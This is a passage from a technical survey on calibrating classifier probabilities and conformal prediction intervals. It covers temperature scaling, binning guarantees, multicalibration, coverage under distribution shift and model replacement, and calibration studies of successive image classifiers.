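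Vector and matrix scaling can change which class the model predicts. If the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 2.0 and 1.8, adding a fitted shift of 0.5 to "dog" raises its logit to 2.3 and changes the prediction to "dog". This may improve accuracy if the model had predicted "dog" too rarely, but it may introduce errors if the shift was fitted to a few unusual examples.

The two-class maps can also change the answer, even though most of them preserve the ranking of cases. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.5 turns a probability of 0.55 into 0.43, which changes a "yes" to a "no" at the usual cut-off of 0.5. To use such maps with more classes, the user fits one map per class ("dog" against everything else) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because each class has its own map, the class with the highest probability may change.

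| Map | Corrected output | Numbers fitted | Loss | Keeps the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Share of "yes" in the bin | M | Squared error | Not always |
| Isotonic regression | Rising step function | Depends on the data | Squared error | Not always |
| Venn-Abers | p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) | Two isotonic fits per case | Squared error | Not always |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 | Log loss | Only if b = 0 and a > 0 |
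| Beta calibration | σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c) | 3 | Log loss | Not always |
| Spline | Smooth curve | Depends on the penalty | Log loss or squared error, with penalty | Not always |
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z/T) | 1 | Log loss | Always |
| Vector scaling | softmax(a_k z_k + b_k) | 2K | Log loss | Not always |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b) | K² + K | Log loss | Not always |
| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W log p + b) | K² + K | Log loss with penalty | Not always |
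| Structured matrix scaling | Matrix scaling after temperature scaling | K² + K, and T | Log loss with penalties | Not always |

In large benchmarks, smooth calibration maps with few or well-regularised parameters tend to do better than binning, and a map's flexibility does not predict how well it works.

### What a map can remove

Suppose a model gives half its cases a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The answer turns out to be "yes" for 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, so the model is overconfident. To see how much of its Brier score a map could remove, take all the cases with the same output p, and let c be the share of them with the answer "yes". With Y as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the error is

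p − Y = (p − c) + (c − Y).

When we square this and average over the group, the cross term vanishes, because c − Y averages to zero. The average of (c − Y)² is c(1 − c). Over all groups, therefore,

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. In the example, they are 0.04 and 0.21, so the model scores 0.25. Every proper score splits in the same way, into the extra loss from predicting p instead of c and the loss that remains when the model predicts c. For log loss, the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between c and p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and the second is the entropy of c. In the example, they are 0.15 and 0.61.

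A map that turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3 removes the calibration error completely. Temperature scaling with T = 2.6 does this by shrinking the logits from ±2.2 to ±0.85. The Brier score falls to 0.21, and no map can lower it further, because a map receives only the output and so gives every case with an output of 0.9 the same new value. A one-to-one map leaves the groups and every c unchanged, so the refinement error stays the same.

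If the map gives two groups the same probability, the refinement error usually rises. This is because the function c(1 − c) curves downwards, so its value at the average of two frequencies is higher than the average of its values at each frequency. In the extreme case, a map that returns 0.5 for everything has zero calibration error, because half of all the answers are "yes", but its refinement error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is no better than the overconfident model's, although the ECE has fallen from 0.2 to zero. Since a map can't reduce refinement error, any improvement in a proper score must come from better calibration.

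Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use this to measure the two parts separately. They prove that the refinement error equals the lowest expected score any map could achieve, so the improvement from the best map equals the calibration error. They fit a temperature after each pass through the training data and treat the remaining loss as an estimate of the refinement error. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different times, so the usual rule of stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend stopping when the refinement error is lowest and removing the calibration error afterwards.

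A related theorem shows that the original network need not be fully trained. In *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) prove that the corrected outputs are calibrated if the map minimises the expected log loss over all functions of the network's outputs. Finding that map requires searching every possible function and knowing the true distribution of the data. In practice, a calibration set may have only a few thousand examples. When Rahimi and colleagues used small neural networks as maps, calibration was often better on the calibration set than on new images.

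### What a finite calibration set can prove

Binning has the clearest guarantee. Each bin's corrected probability is simply an average of yes-or-no answers, and standard inequalities limit how far such an average can be from the true frequency. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, consider n calibration examples in B bins of equal size. With probability at least 1 − α, every bin's stated probability is within

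ε = √( ln(2B/α) ÷ (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The bound holds for any model and any distribution of the data, provided the examples are independent draws from it. It strictly applies to a version that leaves the examples at the bin edges out of the averages. The original method needs a small extra term, 1/⌊n/B⌋.

With α = 0.1, the formula limits the error to at most 11 percentage points for 1,000 examples in 5 bins, 7 points for 5,000 in 10 bins, and 6 points for 20,000 in 22 bins. The best use of a larger set is therefore partly to add bins, which separate the cases more finely. A single bin needs only 150 examples to keep the error to at most 10 points, but it gives every case the same forecast.

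The same examples set the edges of the bins and the averages inside them. Gupta and Ramdas show that this reuse is harmless despite the apparent risk of overfitting, because once the edges are fixed, the examples between two edges behave like independent draws from that range. An earlier proof, which used separate examples for the two steps, required about 17,500 examples for an error of at most 10 points in 90% of cases. The new proof requires 1,500, and 500 were enough in a test on credit-card defaults.

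Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration can't guarantee a small calibration error for every data distribution. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove this for all one-to-one maps in *Distribution-free binary classification*. Most models give nearly every case a different output, and a one-to-one map keeps those outputs different. At most one calibration example then has an output of exactly 0.7312, so the calibration set can't show how often the answer is "yes" at that output. The true frequency might be 0.5 at every output, or each output might have its own fixed answer, "yes" or "no", in no visible pattern. A finite sample can't distinguish these two possibilities, but a forecast of 0.5 is perfect in the first and wrong by 0.5 everywhere in the second. In the worst case, no one-to-one map can guarantee an error below 20 points with 90% probability, however many calibration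 examples there are.

This result describes the worst case, and real frequencies probably change smoothly with the output. If they do, and the chosen formula has roughly the right shape, scaling needs far fewer examples than binning. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) calculate that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples for scaling and B/ε² for binning with B bins, ignoring constant factors. For an error of 0.05 and ten bins, these formulas give 400 for scaling and 4,000 for binning. The comparison assumes that some curve in the scaling family is accurate enough, which the calibration set cannot fully confirm.

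Kumar and colleagues also show that binning underestimates the calibration error of a continuous map, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. For an ImageNet classifier corrected with Platt scaling, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

Their alternative, scaling-binning, first fits a scaling curve, then sorts its outputs into equal-sized bins and returns the curve's average value in each bin. The curve's values within a bin vary much less than the yes-or-no labels, so their average is more precise. The method therefore needs only about 1/ε² + B examples, or 410 in the same comparison. With 100 bins, its calibration error on ImageNet was a fifth of histogram binning's. However, the theorem only guarantees an error close to that of the best curve in the family. If the family fits badly, the result may be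 badly calibrated, although the user can now measure this because the outputs take only B values.

The bound for binning does not depend on the model, so it still holds when a company replaces its model and refits the bins, as long as the new model has not trained on the calibration examples. It does not hold if the company applies the old bins to the new model's outputs. Reusing an old temperature comes with no guarantee either. Suppose the overconfident model from the earlier example is replaced by one that is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.9. The old T of 2.6 would change this correct 0.9 to 0.7.

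### Multicalibration

All the maps so far use only the model's output. Suppose a hospital's model gives 200 patients a 30% risk of complications, and 60 of them have complications, so the model is calibrated at this level. But if 40 of the 100 patients over 65 have complications, compared with 20 of the 100 younger patients, 30% is wrong for both groups. None of these maps can correct this, because all 200 patients have the same output.

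Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, require calibration within each of many groups at once. The user specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as age bands, sexes and patients with diabetes. A model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group S and every stated probability v,

|frequency of "yes" among members of S with output v, minus v| ≤ α.

The definition makes an exception for combinations of group and output that are too rare to check. The basic algorithm is a loop:

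1. Round the model's probabilities to a grid, such as 0.05, 0.15 and so on.
2. For each group and each level on the grid, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency.
3. If a combination with enough cases has a gap larger than α, add the gap to the prediction for every case in it, keeping the result between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

In the hospital example, the loop lowers the risk to 20% for the younger patients and raises it to 40% for the older ones. It may have to return to a group several times, because a correction for older patients also changes the predictions for older patients with diabetes. Apart from rounding, a correction of size d to a share m of all cases lowers the average squared error by md². The loop must eventually stop, because the error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. If every correction affects at least a share m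 of the cases, there can be at most 1/(mα²) corrections.

Multicalibration is still a model-agnostic, post-hoc method in the sense that it needs no access to the model's weights. But it does need the input features that define the groups, both for the calibration examples and for every new case. With those features, it can also reduce refinement error, which an ordinary map cannot do. For the 200 patients, refinement error falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.20, the average of 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.6.

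Multicalibration also needs more data, because the calibration set must contain enough cases for each combination of group and level. The loop also searches the same examples repeatedly for large gaps, some of which will be noise. Using fresh examples in each round would avoid this, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to reuse a single, larger set safely. Later versions, such as MCGrad at Meta, find the groups automatically with decision trees.

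## Limits of the guarantees: single cases, subgroups and changing data

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the method fails badly for one group. Suppose a hospital's prediction intervals for length of stay contain the true value for 60% of patients over 65 and 97.5% of younger patients. If a fifth of the patients are over 65, overall coverage is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 90%, but the error rate for older patients is 40%, four times the overall rate.

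### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

A doctor would prefer conditional coverage, meaning that among all patients with the same record, 90% of the intervals contain the truth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier proof that no method can usefully guarantee this from a finite number of examples for every distribution of the data. A method with that guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every record that has no chance of recurring exactly. Records that include a continuous measurement, such as weight, have no such chance. If a record held only sex and blood group, each combination would recur often and the hospital could calibrate it separately.

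Barber and colleagues then try a weaker target: 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however someone defines the group. Calibrating for 99% coverage overall is a crude way to achieve this. Even if all the misses fell in one group with 10% of the patients, they would affect only a tenth of that group. The main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better when records do not recur. For example, if errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one day for every record, the intervals must extend at least 2.58 days on either side of the prediction on average, compared with 1.64 for ordinary 90% coverage. If the groups can be as small as 1% of patients, the intervals must be about twice as wide as ordinary ones.

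The proof uses the fact that no two records are the same. Suppose 10% of patients have stays that are unusually long or short for someone with their record. The guarantee covers only groups that can be defined from the records. On a very long list of patients, each with a different record, the unusual patients are such a group, because the records alone are enough to pick them out. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including random draws from this list, so the intervals must cover 90% of the unusual patients on it. A few hundred draws from a long enough list look just like draws from the real population, because the same patient almost never comes up twice. The intervals must therefore be wide enough to contain most of the extreme outcomes in the real population too.

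This argument doesn't depend on how the method produces its intervals, so it applies to every model. A better model can make the intervals narrower, but it cannot provide the missing guarantee. Under some assumptions about the data, such as that outcomes change smoothly with the record, some methods approach conditional coverage as the number of examples grows.

### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

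Useful guarantees are possible for a limited set of groups. If the groups do not overlap, the hospital can calibrate each one separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group, and a 90% target requires at least nine examples per group. Older patients would get wider intervals and younger patients narrower ones.

For groups that overlap, such as patients over 65 and patients with diabetes, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the single threshold with a function of the record. For example, a patient's threshold could be a base amount plus an adjustment for each group the patient belongs to. They fit these amounts by quantile regression. For a 90% target, this minimizes a loss that adds 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which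 it falls short. Raising the diabetes adjustment slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 0.9 for every diabetic patient whose score is above the threshold and raises it at a rate of 0.1 for every one whose score is below. These changes cancel when 10% of diabetic patients have scores above their thresholds. The same is true of every other group, so the best fit has 90% coverage in all of them.

This balance has to hold for the new patient too. The method therefore includes the new patient in the fit, trying each possible answer in turn, as full conformal prediction does. Coverage in a group G is then at least 1 − α and, if the scores vary continuously, at most

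1 − α + (number of groups) ÷ ((n + 1) × share of patients in G).

With 999 calibration examples, five groups and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 95% for a group with a tenth of the patients, and between 90% and 91% for a group with half of them. Leaving the new patient out of the fit is simpler but less reliable. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, doing so made coverage noticeably too low when there was one fitted parameter for every 10 or 20 calibration examples.

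The method also protects against changes in the mix of patients. If the share of older patients rises, overall coverage stays at or above 90%, because it is an average of group coverages that are all at least 90%. The hospital does not have to know in advance which groups will grow, as long as the relationship between records and outcomes stays the same. Protection against every possible change in the mix is equivalent to conditional coverage, so it is achievable only for a limited class of changes. If the hospital fits more parameters than it has examples, the intervals become infinite. For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to the fit. They lose the exact 90% guarantee but can estimate the actual coverage under each change.

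### A known change in the inputs

When new cases come from a different source than the calibration examples, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If half of the hospital's new patients are over 65, the original intervals cover only 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 97.5% = 79% of them. The loss can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell below 30% on a second group of patients, against a target of 90%.

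Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change by weighting the calibration scores. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how common an input x is among new cases divided by how common it was among the calibration examples. In the hospital, it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones. For a new input x, each calibration score gets the share

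w(X_i) ÷ (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

The new case gets the remaining share. Its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches 90%.

The proof changes one step of the rank argument. If we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. In the hospital, each older patient is now four times as likely to be the new case as each younger one, and the weights have the same ratio. The guarantee is again 90% coverage on average over the new patients, not within each age group.

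This guarantee holds only if outcomes for a given input have not changed. If older patients with the same record now stay longer than before, the weights do not correct for the change. They also cannot correct for kinds of patients that never appeared in the calibration data. When class frequencies change instead, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method with ratios of class frequencies as the weights, provided each class still produces the same kinds of inputs.

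The ratio is usually unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, p/(1 − p) is proportional to the ratio. This requires many new inputs but no new labels. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a deliberately shifted test set and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage averaged 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. These data had only five input variables, and estimating the ratio is harder with many more.

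Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is (Σw)² ÷ Σw². With 80 younger and 20 older patients in the hospital's calibration set, this is 100² ÷ 156.25 = 64, so the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 64 unweighted ones. Coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to the next. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives guarantees that hold for most individual calibration sets, including when the ratios are estimated. In one of its examples, the ratio is 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everyone else. A bound based on the largest ratio is as loose there as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

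### A bound on the coverage lost

The hospital may suspect that its data are changing without knowing how. For this case Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration example a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. They prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ w_i d_i ÷ (1 + Σ w_i).

Here d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole list of scores would change if the new case and example i swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With exchangeable data every d_i is 0, so the fixed weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage. The formula also bounds the loss of coverage for ordinary conformal prediction, where all weights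 equal 1.

If recent examples resemble the new case more closely, they should have larger weights. One choice is to multiply the weight by a number ρ, such as 0.99, for each step back in time. If the cases are independent and their distribution moves by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the bound is 2 percentage points. A smaller ρ lowers the bound but leaves fewer useful examples, so the intervals tend to be wider.

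Barber and colleagues tested these weights on simulated data and on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90%. They also tried giving recent data more weight when fitting the model itself. The table shows coverage, with the average width of the intervals in brackets:

| Method | Simulation with sudden changes | Simulation with gradual drift | Electricity |
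|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) | 85.2% (0.565) |
| More weight on recent errors | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) | 89.0% (0.606) |
| More weight on recent data in the model too | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Weighting the errors recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Updating the model as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity records to make them exchangeable, all three methods had coverage of 90% to 91%.

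The bound explains why small changes do little harm, but users can rarely calculate it because the distances are unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating them impractical without the underlying probability densities and develops alternatives that use unlabelled data. The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Coverage depends only on the share of scores below a threshold, so *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces the total variation distance with the largest difference in this share at any threshold. In one of its examples, the total variation bound guarantees nothing, but the new bound still supports an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

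### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

If the true answers arrive over time, a method can correct for its past misses. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this approach, adjusting the error rate α used for each new prediction. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adjusts the threshold directly, which is easier to follow.

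Suppose the model predicts a lower and an upper limit for each patient's stay. The method adds padding c_t to both ends, or removes some if c_t is negative. After the patient leaves, err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true stay and 0 if it contained it. The next padding is

c_{t+1} = c_t + η(err_t − α),

where η is a step size chosen by the user. With η = 0.5 days and α = 0.1, a miss widens the next interval by 0.45 days at each end and a hit narrows it by 0.05. One miss therefore balances nine hits.

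If we add up these changes over T patients, all the intermediate paddings cancel:

c_{T+1} − c_1 = η × (number of misses − αT).

Dividing by ηT gives

share of misses − α = (c_{T+1} − c_1) ÷ (ηT).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, as long as the padding stays within fixed limits. The padding stays within limits if the amount needed to just include the true stay is always between −B and B, for some number B. The padding falls once it reaches B, because the interval then cannot miss, and rises once it drops below −B, because the interval then must miss. Starting from zero, it therefore stays between −(B + η) and B + η, and the share of misses differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). With B = 10 days and η = 0.5, that is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 patients.

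The argument assumes this limit on the scores instead of exchangeability. It uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary. Gibbs and Candès do not need the limit, because their method outputs every possible answer when its adjusted error rate falls below 0 and none when it rises above 1. Both versions need the true outcomes. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) show in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* that the same sum works with delayed updates if the outcomes arrive late. However, more misses can then occur before the first correction.

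The result concerns only the long-run share of misses. A method that returns all possible answers nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time also has 90% coverage. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that the online method itself, with a fixed step size, keeps returning empty or all-inclusive sets from time to time, however long it runs. Reducing the step size over time avoids this when the data are stable, and the threshold then settles at the right value.

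The two goals also conflict more generally. The fixed-step method's long-run error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that a method can match split conformal prediction on stable data if its permitted long-run error shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Stricter requirements can make coverage fluctuate from one moment to the next.

The long-run result also doesn't guarantee coverage within each group. The padding responds to the overall share of misses, so it could settle at a level that covers 60% of older patients and 97.5% of younger ones. The hospital could adjust the padding separately for each age group, but each would converge more slowly because it has fewer patients.

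### A model replaced in mid-stream

If the hospital replaces its model while patients keep arriving, it can rescore its old records and recalculate the thresholds immediately, provided it has kept those records and their outcomes. Group memberships and likelihood ratios do not change, because they depend only on the records. But the hospital cannot use the ratios to correct the old model's scores, because the ratios describe a change in the patients, not in the model.

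*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends that after an AI agent is updated, the calibration be repeated on fresh data from the new version, which requires someone to grade the new answers.

If the hospital did not keep the records, it has to wait for outcomes from patients whom the new model has scored. The bound of Barber and colleagues covers this case if we treat the model version as part of the data. In the worst case, scores from before the change say nothing about the new model. With independent cases and weights that fall by a factor ρ per step, the loss after k new outcomes is at most ρ^k. For ρ = 0.99 and a 90% target, this gives:

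| Outcomes since the replacement | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6 points | 53.4% |
| 200 | 13.4 points | 76.6% |
| 300 | 4.9 points | 85.1% |
| 500 | 0.7 points | 89.3% |

A hospital that knows when the model was replaced can do better by discarding the old scores. Nine new outcomes are then enough for a 90% guarantee if the patients are exchangeable, but about 100 are needed to reduce the standard deviation of coverage to 3 percentage points. Giving older scores gradually less weight is more useful when a supplier changes the model without notice.

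The online method can continue through the change with its old padding. The long-run result still holds, because the derivation allows a different model at every step, as long as the limit B applies to all of them. But with the numbers above and a padding of zero, the intervals could miss the first 23 patients after the change before the padding passed 10 days. A larger step size would shorten such a run but make the intervals less stable. If the hospital has past records with known outcomes, it can shorten the adjustment period by running the new model on them, with its own padding, before the replacement.

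## Experiments on successive generations of image classifiers

The leading image classifiers of the mid-2010s were overconfident, while several from the early 2020s are underconfident. Temperature scaling can correct both errors if the user fits a new temperature to each model. Reusing a temperature fitted to an overconfident model makes an underconfident model even more underconfident.

### Overconfident networks and their successors

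The image classifiers Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 161-layer DenseNet from 0.063 to 0.020 and that of a 152-layer ResNet from 0.055 to 0.019.

On CIFAR-100, making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE. Guo and colleagues suggested, but could not prove, that this happens because once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test images rose.

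*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that the trend toward worse calibration in larger, more accurate networks had not continued. Two of the best-calibrated families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, while MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. Both were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling.

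Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, though more accurate. But at any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than those of BiT, a family of ResNets. The amount of training data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models whose initial training (pretraining) had used 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a small version was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspect that the design of the network matters more. (They used 100 bins, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, who used 15.)

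### Rankings before and after correction

Temperature scaling also changed how the families compared. Several families overlapped before the correction because some models were too confident or too cautious on average, but these families separated clearly afterwards. This raises the question of whether a model that is well calibrated before correction is still among the best after it.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested this on 117,702 small convolutional networks. The networks came from *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a collection built for research on the automatic design of networks. They cover 39,234 distinct architectures, which differ in how their layers connect or in how wide the layers are. Each architecture was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced form of ImageNet.

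Tao and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network on a fifth of the test images and ranked the networks by ECE before and after the correction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Among the networks that differ in their connections, the coefficient was close to zero on CIFAR-10, with similar results on the other two datasets. They found the same for 11 vision transformers. For six well-known convolutional networks, each trained with three different losses, the coefficient was negative on CIFAR-100.

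Temperature scaling therefore affects models differently. A badly calibrated network can improve so much that it ends up better calibrated than one that started ahead of it. The ECE before correction is a poor guide for a company that is choosing a replacement model and plans to refit the temperature.

Noise may explain some of the missing correlation. The errors that remain after temperature scaling are small, and their measured size depends heavily on the number of bins. The corrected ECE was about twice as large with 100 bins and five times as large with 500, and the rankings from these two bin counts barely agreed. The uncorrected ECE was much less sensitive to the number of bins.

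Results on one dataset were also a poor guide to results on another. The architectures' rankings by uncorrected ECE on CIFAR-10 and on the reduced ImageNet were unrelated, and among the 1,000 most accurate architectures they were negatively related. Users therefore have to measure a model's calibration on the kind of data they will apply it to, such as hospital scans.

### Underconfident networks

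*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones. The older ones were a 50-layer ResNet, a ViT and the Swin Transformer, which processes an image in small windows. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images.

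All three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence, so its average confidence was about 77%. Minderer and colleagues had found that calibration improved from one generation to the next, but here it got worse.

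Hekler and colleagues then fitted a separate temperature for each model on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. The table shows two of their results beside those of Guo and colleagues. Both groups used 15 bins but drew them differently.

| Network | Study | Confidence before correction | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | Guo and colleagues | Too high | 0.063 | 0.020 |
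| ResNet-152 | Guo and colleagues | Too high | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Vision Transformer | Hekler and colleagues | Too high | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | Hekler and colleagues | Too low | 0.094 | 0.016 |

ConvNeXt had the largest calibration error of the four before temperature scaling and the smallest afterwards. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which was enough for ConvNeXt because its error came mostly from overall underconfidence. It barely changed the Swin Transformer's error. Isotonic regression and splines, which can correct different confidence levels by different amounts, gave lower ECEs than temperature scaling for all six models.

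Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. They mention the networks' design, extensive pretraining and modern regularisation as possible reasons. Such regularisation includes mixup and label smoothing, which discourage extreme confidence.

### Why an old temperature fails

Suppose an old model with two classes is right 80% of the time when it outputs 0.90. The logit of 0.90 is 2.20 and the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, so the correct temperature is 2.20/1.39 = 1.58. Its replacement is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.80, so the correct temperature for the new model is 1.39/2.20 = 0.63.

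If the company keeps the old temperature, it divides the new model's logit of 1.39 by 1.58 and gets 0.87, which is a probability of 0.71. This increases the model's underconfidence from 10 percentage points to 19. Any temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so it always makes an underconfident model worse. If the company fits the temperature again, the new value can be below 1, and the corrected probability is 0.90.

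Keeping the old temperature can also do harm when both models are overconfident, because it overcorrects a new model that is only slightly overconfident. In this example, the old value of 1.58 brings the new model's logits closer to the correctly scaled ones only if the new model needs a temperature above about 1.23.

Hekler and colleagues refitted the temperature for every model, so they did not measure this loss directly. Fillioux and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they applied a single temperature of 1.1 to 17 pretrained image models. They had kept each model's pretrained weights fixed and trained a new output layer for ImageNet, using the same procedure for all 17. The ECE fell for 14 of the models, by up to 0.026, and rose for the other three, by 0.002 to 0.004.

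A shared temperature can therefore work reasonably well for models that have the same kind of training and err in the same direction. But Fillioux and colleagues chose the value after trying 14 temperatures on these models, which is a more favourable test than reusing a temperature from a retired model. The three failures also show that even similar models need to be checked.

### Corrupted and unusual images

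A change in the data can reverse a model's error too. Hekler and colleagues kept each model's temperature from the ordinary ImageNet images and tested it on 97 shifted versions of the dataset. Ninety-five of these had computer-generated corruption of one of 19 kinds, such as fog, blur or compression, at one of five severity levels. The other two contained real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new pictures collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 that a ResNet had misclassified.

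As the corruption became more severe, all six models made more mistakes. The ECE of the older models rose, as earlier studies had found, but the uncorrected ECE of the newer ones fell. Corruption generally lowers accuracy more than confidence, which widens the gap between them for an overconfident model but at first narrows it for an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

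The temperature fitted on clean images can then do harm. If the underconfident model from the example above is right 60% of the time when it outputs 0.60 for corrupted images, that probability needs no correction, but the temperature of 0.63 would still raise it to 0.66. Temperature scaling harmed EVA in this way at the two highest levels of corruption, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. The three other maps in the study also made its ECE worse. Even the mild change to ImageNet-V2 made the corrections harmful for EVA. ConvNeXt still benefited from them on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A.

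The corrections still helped the ResNet and the ViT on both sets of real photographs, though less on ImageNet-A. This is probably because these models were overconfident on clean images and even more so on difficult ones. A temperature above 1 therefore correctly lowered their confidence, though not by enough.

The newer models nevertheless had lower ECEs after correction than the older ones, even on severely shifted images. The more flexible maps also lost much of their advantage. On the most severely corrupted images, temperature scaling gave the ViT a lower ECE than isotonic regression or splines did.

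Refitting on corrupted images would remove most of the harm, but someone would first have to label examples of the corruption.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also adapted four of the networks (ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT) to medical tasks. For each task, they first trained only a new output layer and then trained the whole network. The datasets contained 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 pictures of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans.

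The ranking from ImageNet did not hold. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The post-hoc maps helped about as much on the skin pictures as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable, although isotonic regression and splines had been better on ImageNet, possibly because flexible maps overfit when the calibration set is small, as it must be for a dataset of 780 images.

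The unusual behaviour under corruption also disappeared. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin pictures, the ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the newer networks' robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs, not from their design. The result also means that further training on a new task can change a network's calibration even if its design stays the same, so a fine-tuned network counts as a new model for calibration purposes.

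### Prediction sets from 17 pretrained models

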